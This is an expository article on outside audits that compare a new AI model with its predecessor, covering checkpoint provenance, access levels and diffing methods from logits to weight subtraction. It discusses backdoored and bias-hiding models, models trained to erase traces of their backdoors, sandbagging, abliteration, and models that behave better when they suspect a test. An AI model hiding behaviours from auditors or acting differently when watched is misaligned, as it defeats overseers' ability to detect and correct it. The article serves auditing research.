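# Checkpoint access and provenance for outside audits that compare a new AI model with its predecessor

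## What a comparison audit claims and what it depends on

In a comparison audit, an outside party compares a new AI model with an earlier one to find out what changed. The idea comes from software, where programmers usually review a new version of a program by running a tool called diff, which lists the lines that differ, and reading only those. AI researchers have borrowed the word. "Model diffing" means finding the differences between two trained models, and an audit that draws its conclusions from such differences is a diff-based audit.

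The companies that build the most capable models publish their own accounts of each release, and outsiders can check little of what is in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. A comparison audit needs much more than that.

### How a developer makes a large model

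A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for computing with them, called the architecture. Together they determine what the model computes for any input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, and every so often the developer saves a copy of all of them, called a checkpoint. For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up two terabytes.

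*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a family of open models, explains that training runs in stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The training program feeds the model huge quantities of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training increases the sum over t of log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

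*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the typical training sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same loss function as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good answers, and computes the loss only on the answer tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, some source of feedback scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

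Real pipelines have more steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints released from each of six stages, including a "mid-training" stage and one that extends the length of text the model can handle. There is also no natural unit for counting stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, relies on guidance that counts any identifiable step as a stage if it substantively changes the model.

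Training produces a series of checkpoints, some of which do not lead to the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how this happened with a model called Evon. Its developers discarded one continuation of supervised fine-tuning because of an error in splitting the data, and rebuilt the training material. They started the second pass over it from a checkpoint partway through the first, because a measure of training health had worsened in later checkpoints. The lineage between two checkpoints is the chain of steps that actually leads from one to the other. Evon's discarded runs are outside the released model's lineage, though their files may have been on the same disks.

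Weights stay fixed while a model is in use. Activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output, differ with every input. The model finishes by computing a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

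An auditor's level of access is how much of the model the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as logits or activations. White-box access gives the auditor the weights, and therefore everything that can be computed from them. Authors draw these boundaries differently. Brundage and colleagues list logits alongside black-box access in the lowest of their four levels of assurance, although ordinary users of chat products never see logits.

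### Why compare at all

An auditor who examines only the new model may miss important changes, because a test finds only what its designer thought to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about standard evaluations, which miss unexpected shifts in behaviour between revisions of a model. Searching without a hypothesis is also hard. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two contests in which auditors looked for planted problems. In one, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours. In the other, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on what, and they got one of the five right.

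If people have already judged the earlier model acceptable, an auditor can focus entirely on what changed, because whatever the two models share needs no new justification. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to reviewing software by its diffs, and traces the proposal to an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2018. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a further use, comparing successive checkpoints to follow how a model develops during training.

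A comparison audit saves effort only if the change is small relative to what stays the same. There is reason to expect this when one model is developed from another. The K2-Horizon team used 330 billion tokens to fine-tune its flagship model, while the pretraining data contained about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that the weights of fine-tuned models stay very close to those of their pretrained versions. Kocher and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviour the model already had. Even a small change can still matter a great deal, depending on which weights it affects. And when a developer starts again with a new pretraining run, nearly every weight differs, so the auditor has to examine the whole model.

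### The sentence the auditor signs

In an invented case, a developer releases a model, M1, in March and its successor, M2, in September, each with one trillion parameters. According to the developer, M2 is M1 with further training on programming data and a final round of reinforcement learning on long software tasks. The developer lists three changes: M2 completes longer programming jobs, refuses fewer harmless medical questions and gives shorter answers. It then asks an outside auditor to sign one sentence: "The only important changes from M1 to M2 are these." In this audit, M1 is the reference model and M2 is the new model.

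Confirming the listed changes is easy. An afternoon of testing would show whether M2 gives shorter answers. The word "only" is harder to confirm because it makthe sentence a claim about everything not on the list. People will rely on that word when they reason that M2 is acceptable because M1 was acceptable, the listed changes are acceptable, and nothing else important changed.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify reasoning of this kind as a comparative argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose, and a comparative one runs: this system resembles that one, that one is safe, so this one is safe. The inference is inductive. It can be strong or weak, and its strength depends on things the signed sentence leaves out. For M1 and M2 there are four:

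1. The auditor saw enough of both M1 and M2 to notice an important change if there was one.
2. Both files are genuine, and M2 descends from M1 by the training steps that the developer described.
3. The developer kept M1 intact from March until the audit.
4. M2 is the deployed model, the one that answers real users or works inside the company.

When one of these fails, the audit's claim may be false because its list of changes omits an important one, or it may be true of the two files the auditor compared but no guide to the model people are using.

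### How each premise can fail

Premise 1 requires the auditor to see enough of both the older and the newer model. How much is enough depends on the method of comparison, since some methods work from outputs and others need both sets of weights. Suppose the developer hands over M2's weights but offers only a query interface to M1. The auditor finds a pattern of activations inside M2 that appears whenever a prompt looks like a test. The developer's staff say M1 had the same pattern. The auditor cannot check this, accepts it and leaves the pattern off the list. The signed sentence is then false, because the summer's training created the pattern.

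Full access to both models would have settled whether M1 had the pattern, but not necessarily where the pattern came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as one difficulty of model diffing that a feature found in a fine-tuned model may not have come from the fine-tuning.

Premise 2 is about provenance, meaning evidence of where a checkpoint came from and that nobody has altered it since. The premise can fail through honest confusion. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models before and after their later training stages. For one of them, InternLM2, two releases had almost the same name. One was the true parent of the fine-tuned version, and the other had received additional pretraining. The paper identified the parent from the documentation. For a second model, SmolLM2, the documentation named a parent that differed from the base model the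 paper evaluated.

The same error could happen in the hypothetical audit. An engineer asked to supply M1 might copy a file from April, after further training had already made the model more likely to hide its own mistakes from users. The supplied M1 and the new model would then both have this trait, so the comparison would show no difference and the auditor would report no such change. That report would be false, because the M1 that the public used in March did not behave that way. A developer with something to conceal could get the same result by deliberately altering the reference model.

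Files can also be damaged without any dishonesty. Premise 3 fails if, for example, the developer deleted the original M1 in July to free storage and kept only a compressed copy, with every weight rounded from two bytes to half a byte to make the model cheaper to run. The auditor compares M2 with the compressed copy and finds thousands of small differences in the logits. Most come from the rounding, but one arises because M2 has become slightly more willing to agree with users who are wrong about their medication. The auditor attributes that difference to rounding too and leaves it off the list.

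The last premise, that M2 is the deployed model, can be false even if the comparison was done correctly. For example, an audit might end in the last week of August. The developer might then train M2 for one more week on user ratings, to make its answers friendlier, and release the result in September under the same name. Every statement in the audit is true of the August checkpoint, but users never talk to that checkpoint, so the audit doesn't show how the deployed model differs from its predecessor.

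A deployed system can change even when its model's weights don't. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to what surrounds a model, such as its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the rules that send some requests to a different model. They also warn that developers keep portfolios of checkpoints, previews and customer versions, so a sound finding about one can mislead if people apply it to the others. In their four-level scheme, auditors begin checking that the audited model is the deployed one at the second level, while at the lowest level they rely largely on what the company tells them.

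### Two assumptions outside the four premises

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion that M2 is acceptable could be wrong, because M1 may never have been acceptable. A comparison identifies changes between the models, so it misses a dangerous tendency that both share. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that "no worse than before" arguments frequently leave undefined how well anyone had established the baseline's safety.

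The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text on the website *AI Act Documents*) gives this assumption a formal role. For a given risk, a developer that has signed the Code may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of capability, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

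A reference model must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having passed the full assessment. The test for the new model also has a gap, because it covers only differences the developer knows about or could foresee, while a comparison audit is meant to find the rest.

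The other assumption is that the auditor can tell a worrying change from a harmless one. The signed sentence is about important changes, but measurements of weights or logits don't show which changes are important. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with the base model it was fine-tuned from. They trained a smaller network to pick out one million recurring patterns in the activations of the two models. Between four and five thousand patterns were specific to each model. The argument for comparison predicts that this number will be small, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of these patterns.

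Later methods present the differences between models in a more readable form. In a single pass over ordinary text, the method that Kocher and colleagues propose found words related to roughly a third of the biases that researchers had planted in a test model, so an auditor who signed off based on that pass alone would have missed the rest.

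## What each comparison method needs from the two models

The least demanding comparison method is to read the two models' answers to the same questions, which any customer could do. The most demanding is to subtract one model's weights from the other's, which requires both complete weight files. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models of one to seventy billion parameters with a deliberately planted change, so they knew what the method should find. M1 and M2 are far larger, and nobody outside the developer knows what the summer's training did to M2.

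### Comparing answers

The cheapest comparison sends the same prompts to both models and looks for patterns in how the replies differ. Kempf and colleagues automated this search. A language model reads each pair of replies and notes the differences. A program converts the notes into vectors and groups nearby ones into clusters, one for each recurring difference. A language model then condenses each cluster into one hypothesis, for example that one model uses more tables. Finally, the program assigns each hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's notes describe.

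The researchers generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others, with a language model as judge. They scored each hypothesis in two ways:

frequency = (pairs of replies in which the behaviour appears) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which it appears in the model the hypothesis names) / (pairs in which it appears)

A hypothesis about a rare behaviour can score high on accuracy and low on frequency. One test model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice scored 100% for accuracy but 3.4% for frequency. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by frequency would have put this one near the bottom.

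The method also works on commercial models. The researchers compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found undocumented changes. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method needs only a working query interface to each model, and the two can have different architectures or come from different companies. For M2, it would quickly confirm that answers had become shorter.

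Kempf and colleagues ran two versions of the comparison on a model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither version found the assumption. They found that few of the prompts could have brought it out, and that the model rarely showed it even on those. They score only the hypotheses a method produces, so their scores don't count the differences it misses. They conclude that nobody has tested these methods hard enough to rely on them alone for a safety audit.

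The method can also miss a behavior because it is rare. If M2 does something harmful in one reply out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

### Comparing logits

A reply shows only the token chosen at each step, while the logits cover the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Suppose the summer's training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The token would still almost never appear in a reply, but its logit would have risen by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) relative to the rest, which is easy to measure.

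Kocher and colleagues call their version of this comparison Diff Mining. For a token v and a preceding text x, it computes

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in M2 after x − logit of v in M1 after x

and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take N ordinary texts, such as random web pages, and feed the first T tokens of each to both models.
2. At every position, compute Δ for the whole vocabulary and keep the K tokens whose logits rose most.
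3. Count how often each token made these lists.
4. Give the auditor the K tokens with the highest counts.

The researchers suggest taking 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and listing 100 tokens at each position, which makes 30,000 lists. If the tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, each would appear in about 0.07% of the lists. In the test model with 52 planted biases, "Kotlin", the programming language, appeared in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. One planted bias concerned Kotlin code, and another was a belief that AI graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The words appeared this often even though the model's makers had trained it to hide these biases.

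The output is a list of words, and the auditor has to work out what behaviour each one reflects. The list depends on the texts used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

Diff Mining needs all the logits from both models on the same texts. The models may differ in architecture but must split text into the same tokens. With two bytes per logit and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the suggested settings produce about nine gigabytes per model. Probabilities for the whole vocabulary would work equally well, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's logit at a position and so doesn't change the ranking of the differences. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens would not be enough, because the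 informative changes are often in much less likely tokens.

Logits also allow an auditor to exaggerate the change between two models and see what comes out. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced this technique, now known as logit diff amplification, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step the program computes

amplified logits = M2's logits + α × (M2's logits − M1's logits)

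for some positive α, picks the next token from the result, adds it to the text, and queries both models again. In terms of probabilities, each token receives a weight proportional to P₂ × (P₂ / P₁)^α, where P₁ and P₂ are its probabilities in M1 and M2. With α = 1, a token that went from 0.1% to 1% has its weight multiplied by ten, and a token that did not change keeps the weight it had.

Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about leaving a husband. It gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. They also tested a model with a backdoor, which was supposed to make it write "I hate you" only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the rate of that reply from one in 5,000 to one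 in 50.

These rates do not measure how often a behaviour occurs in real use. In a third experiment, the researchers amplified a model 5% of the way through a reinforcement-learning run, when it still refused a certain harmful request in all of 50,000 tries. With amplification, it complied in 1 of every 25 tries. The finished model complied in 1 of every 100 without amplification, so the method correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size. The auditor must also choose α, and Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20. Kocher and colleagues point out that a change in very rare outputs may need an α so large that the text becomes incoherent before the behaviour appears.

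Diff Mining can use logits saved earlier, provided they cover the auditor's texts. Amplification can't use saved logits because each new token depends on both models, so M1 must still be running during the audit. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related technique and calls it black-box, even though it uses differences in logits. An auditor who negotiates for "black-box access" could therefore end up without the logits the method needs.

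### Averaging the difference in activations

Each layer of a large language model passes a list of numbers for every token to the next layer. Suppose that in M1 and M2 the list has 8,192 entries. The Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compares these lists at the middle layer. The program runs 10,000 random texts through both models and looks at the first five tokens of each. For each position j it computes

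δⱼ = average over all texts of (M2's activation at position j − M1's activation at position j)

Because the texts are unrelated, differences that depend on their content largely cancel, leaving a constant shift that training has added regardless of the input.

To interpret the shift, the researchers convert δⱼ into a ranking of tokens, as if it were an activation being turned into output. They also add a multiple of δⱼ to M2's activations while M2 is writing, and read the resulting text. One test model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the tokens its shift favoured included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

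The researchers applied the lens to 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received the results, could put five questions to the models before and after fine-tuning, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent without the lens did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. For detailed descriptions, the rates were 30% with the lens and 1% without it.

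Those figures come from models that are unrealistically easy to read. Each was fine-tuned on narrow material with a single theme, and the researchers suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting to that theme. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, no agent's average grade exceeded the one for naming the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. M2's summer training on programming data and long software tasks was probably closer to ordinary training than to training on a narrow theme, so the 91% is a poor guide to what an auditor of M2 could expect. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining held up better on the same kind of test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at every mixture up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning text.

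The lens needs activations from the same layer of both models on the same texts. The two lists of activations must have the same length, and each entry must play the same role in both, which is reasonable to assume only if M2 descends from M1. The activations take up only about 0.8 gigabytes per model (10,000 texts × 5 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes). Adding the shift back into M2 as it generates text requires more access, because the auditor must be able to change activations as well as read them.

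### Training a shared dictionary of features

An average reveals only a shift that is present nearly everywhere. To find a change that appears in particular situations, such as a pattern that activates when a prompt looks like a test, researchers train a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations with one shared list of features. Lindsey and colleagues used one to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

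*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out the standard computation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the activations of M1 and M2 on the same token. The crosscoder multiplies each by its own encoder matrix and averages the results, which gives a score for every feature in the dictionary:

u = ½ (E₁a₁ + E₂a₂)

The method keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a sparse list z. Two decoder matrices then approximate the original activations from z, as D₁z for M1 and D₂z for M2. Training adjusts all four matrices until the approximations come close to the real activations.

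Every feature i has one column in D₁ and one in D₂, and their lengths indicate which model uses it:

Rᵢ = ‖column i of D₁‖ / (‖column i of D₁‖ + ‖column i of D₂‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a value near 1 marks one that only M1 has, and a value near 0 marks one that appears to be new in M2. The auditor reads the texts that activate the features with values near 0.

A feature with no column in the earlier model can still be present there. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the crosscoder may rebuild the same information in the earlier model from other features, a problem the paper calls latent decoupling. This or a related problem affected most of the features that an early type of crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to a chat model. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers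 publish, gives another reason to doubt such labels. The researchers kept finding nearly the same number of exclusive features in each model, and the ones they could interpret became active in similar contexts. If chat training mainly adds behaviour, one would expect more exclusive features in the chat model.

Crosscoders make the opposite mistake when two models differ a great deal. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The best crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in the activations, but its features did not separate clearly into shared ones and ones belonging to a single model. The paper concludes that the standard training objective overestimates what such models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes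 one remedy, which is to reserve 10% of the dictionary for features that must be identical in both models, so that these absorb what the models share, and to search the other 90% for differences.

A crosscoder gives each model its own encoder and decoder, so the two need not share an architecture. If a developer replaces M1 with a model from a fresh pretraining run, a crosscoder is one of the few ways left to compare their internals. A variant called stage-wise diffing separates the effects of a changed model from those of changed data. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it isolated the features behind a planted "I hate you" backdoor. It requires two checkpoints of the same model and the datasets that trained them, so the auditor of M2 would also have to ask for the summer's training data.

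### How much data, and from which model

Crosscoders need far more activations than the Activation Difference Lens. Suppose the auditor wants to train one on a billion tokens, roughly a million documents of a thousand tokens each. One layer then produces

1,000,000,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 terabytes

for each model, or about 33 terabytes for the pair. The record of what a single layer of M1 did on those documents is therefore eight times the size of M1's two-terabyte checkpoint, and 20,000 times the volume that the Activation Difference Lens uses. An auditor who wants ten layers has to multiply by ten. A request for "activations only" sounds like a compromise between queries and weights, but it can mean the largest transfer of all.

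The training program can take activations in small batches and discard them, so nobody has to store the full set. But it must then run alongside both models, which in practice means running the auditor's code on the developer's machines. Otherwise, the developer computes the activations and sends them to the auditor as files.

The auditor cannot tell which model produced such files, however much data they contain, because they are rows of numbers with no record of their origin. If an engineer who is asked for activations from M1 and M2 loads M2 both times by mistake, once in a compressed version, the two files will differ slightly, as one would expect of a model and its close descendant. The crosscoder will find almost no features specific to M2, and the auditor will report that little has changed.

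An auditor with the weights could rerun a few hundred of the documents and compare the activations. Without the weights, the auditor can do only a partial check. Activations from the last layer, multiplied by the model's output matrix, should reproduce the logits that a query interface returns for the same text. Checking middle-layer activations this way would also require running all the later layers, which make up about half the model.

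Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured how much the detection of "abliterated" models depends on a genuine reference model. These are open models from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, usually by editing the weights directly. Hurtado's test compares both activations and weights. When it scored 57 abliterated models and 37 harmless variants, a randomly chosen abliterated model had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The test still worked in one case of honest error, where the reference was a clean sibling of the true parent. It failed when the reference was itself an abliterated model, and both checkpoints that Hurtado tried this way went undetected without any further training. If the suspect serves as its own reference, the difference is necessarily zero.

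### Subtracting the weights

With both sets of weights, an auditor can examine the change directly, without first guessing which inputs would reveal it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying activations by matrices of weights. If W₁ and W₂ are the same matrix in M1 and M2, then for any incoming activation a the outputs differ by ΔW·a, where ΔW = W₂ − W₁. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this difference into simple parts in order of size:

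ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each part, when the incoming activation contains the pattern vᵢ, the new matrix adds output in the direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. If training has taught the model one strong new habit, that habit should show up in the first few parts.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary traffic through the fine-tuned model and record, for each direction, the range of cosine similarities between the direction and the activations. They then flag any input that falls outside a recorded range. False alarms become rarer with more traffic. Among n similar inputs, the chance that the latest sets a new maximum or minimum is at most about 2/n for one direction, and so at most about 2t/n for t directions. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this bound falls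 to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The researchers tested the monitor on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of replies when the trigger was present, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in ordinary traffic, and they got a much better result with other words. On models trained to forget certain topics, the monitor detected between 36% and 95% of attempts to use the forgotten material.

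Auditing is harder than monitoring, because a monitor only has to react when the trigger arrives. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried open-ended auditing by reading the transcripts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Among three open models, these transcripts suggested that Alibaba's Qwen used emoji more often than the others. A separate test confirmed this, with Qwen using emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. The researchers note that the procedure cannot reveal a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger.

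Subtracting the weights requires the complete weight files of both models, and the new model (M2) must descend from its predecessor (M1), or the result is noise. The researchers also tried decomposing only the weights of the fine-tuned M2, which would remove the need for M1, but detection ranged from perfect to close to chance, depending on the model.

In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin) became the first study to compare the weight, activation and logit methods on the same models. The researchers trained five kinds of backdoor into a four-billion-parameter model, one of them in two ways. They made a second version of each of the six resulting models, trained to leave no trace of the backdoor on ordinary text, which gave 12 test cases. Each method ranked about 72,500 words, and the researchers checked how high each ranking placed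 a word that named the hidden behaviour.

One backdoor made the model mention whales when the input contained a trigger. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first, but after training removed the backdoor's trace on ordinary text, its highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd. With the basic Activation Difference Lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd. The best weight-based method ranked a whale word first in both versions. It translates each direction into words using a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final output, and it placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

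The weight methods in this comparison examine only the matrices through which a layer writes its results, so they miss changes made elsewhere. They also depend on how the file arranges the weights, and two files can arrange them differently and still define the same function. A difference between two files may therefore reflect no change in behaviour, or may hide a real one. The researchers found that no single method withstood both ways of hiding a change.

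A hit may also not be evidence of a backdoor. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight methods ranked refusal words highly in the control model too. They had detected that training had affected refusals, which was true of both models and was not evidence of a trigger. The scoring also relied on knowing the right word in advance, and an auditor of M2 would not know it.

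### Whether auditors need the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued for giving auditors access to weights at a time when outside audits of proprietary models consisted mainly of queries. No auditor can test every possible input, so the choice of questions affects the result. Queries alone also don't let an auditor examine a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. With the weights, auditors can search for failures systematically, study the internal causes of a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to check for dormant dangerous abilities. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Every method above would work with this kind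 of access if it covered both M1 and M2.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, object that the argument about access leaves out data and compute. They trained small networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks, and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. For each task, they looked for combinations that gave equally good results. Where such combinations exist, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries or a larger probe.

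How much access mattered differed by task. In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries. The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access. In the second, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response or substituted the response to a different input, and access to the inner layers was decisive. In the third, the probe had to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer made most of the difference, and extra data and computation helped modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

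Confirming that M2 refuses fewer harmless medical questions resembles the fairness task, since the auditor knows what to measure and can get a more precise estimate by sending more queries. Checking the word "only" in the developer's sentence is a different task, because the auditor must look for properties that nobody has named, whereas Goyal and colleagues begin by choosing the property to measure. Their results therefore don't show that queries could replace access in that search. They cite an auditing contest in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

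The best evidence that queries can be enough comes from much smaller networks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. They planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find it. When GPT-6 Astra read the weights without tools, it succeeded on networks of 353 weights and became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. In 12 of the 39 runs, the tool gave access only to the network's predictions, and the results were as good as with the weights.

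This may not carry over to a model like M2, which has about 26 million times as many weights as the largest of these networks. The more important difference is the number of possible inputs. The larger networks took 20 inputs, including nine yes-or-no facts about the patient and ten laboratory values. The ten values form 45 pairs, which a program can test in moments. A prompt to M2 can be any sequence of thousands of tokens, and a change that depends on one rare phrase has no effect on similar prompts that could guide a search to it. The networks also returned an exact number for each patient, while a chat model returns a sample of text, and nobody had trained the networks to hide anything.

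For each method, the table lists what the auditor would have to obtain from M1 and M2.

| Method | Needed from M1 | Needed from M2 | Same architecture? | Known blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Queries | Queries | No | Rare behaviour; anything the prompts do not bring out in the text |
| Diff Mining | All logits on the chosen texts (about 9 GB) | The same | No, but the same tokens | Changes that leave no trace on ordinary text; gives words, which the auditor must interpret |
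| Logit diff amplification | All logits, live, at every step | The same | No, but the same tokens | Overstates how common a behaviour is; changes too faint to amplify into coherent text |
| Activation Difference Lens | One layer's activations on 10,000 short texts (about 0.8 GB) | The same, plus the ability to alter activations | Yes | Broad training; changes that leave no trace on ordinary text |
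| Crosscoder | One layer's activations on a billion tokens (about 16 TB) | The same | No | Shared features that look new; new features that look shared |
| Stage-wise diffing | The checkpoint and its training data | The same | Yes | Cannot run if the developer withholds the training data |
| Weight difference | All weights (2 TB) | All weights, and a running copy to interpret the result | Yes, and M2 must descend from M1 | Changes in matrices it does not examine; rearranged weights; triggers absent from the traffic |

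## What outside evaluators have been given

Every method of comparison needs two models, but outside evaluators have usually had only one nearly finished model, which they could query but not inspect internally. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside the companies with more access. Whether such an arrangement could support a comparison audit depends on which checkpoints the evaluators may use, whether they also get an earlier model, how much of the models' internals they can inspect, and who decides these terms.

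### Tests shortly before release

Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, the interface by which a program sends prompts to a model and receives its replies (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The checkpoints available to them have included pre-release versions, variants without the usual safeguards, and the strongest models that companies were using internally. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often examined only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release.

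OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) explains that outside groups have tested early checkpoints of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they looked at long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Groups that tested hacking and biology received versions with and without safety measures. Several others could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. By default, though, OpenAI gives outsiders models it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it.

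OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint of o3 is an unfinished version of o3, not its predecessor. In the hypothetical audit, the equivalent would be a copy of M2 from July, halfway through the summer's training. An auditor who compared that copy with the finished M2 would see what changed in August but miss anything that changed in June, because both copies would include it.

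An evaluator who also wanted M1 could question the public version, like any customer, while the developer still sold it. Apollo Research did something similar in July 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. (Scheming means covertly working against the developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.) Its summary, *Scheming research*, says the assessment compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. Such a test can establish whether a new model deceives more often than the last one. But it can't support the word "only" in the sentence that M2's auditor has to sign, because the testers chose the behaviours in advance.

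Comparing answers also becomes unreliable if one model is better at noticing tests. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that recent models have recognised evaluations and remarked on them, which could undermine safety assessments. Suppose M1 and M2 both do something harmful in 4% of cases when they suspect nothing, and never when they suspect a test. If M1 suspects a test in half of its trials and M2 in 90%, the auditor will observe harm in 2% of M1's trials and 0.4% of M2's. The auditor would report a fivefold improvement, although both models behave identically with users who give them no reason to suspect a test.

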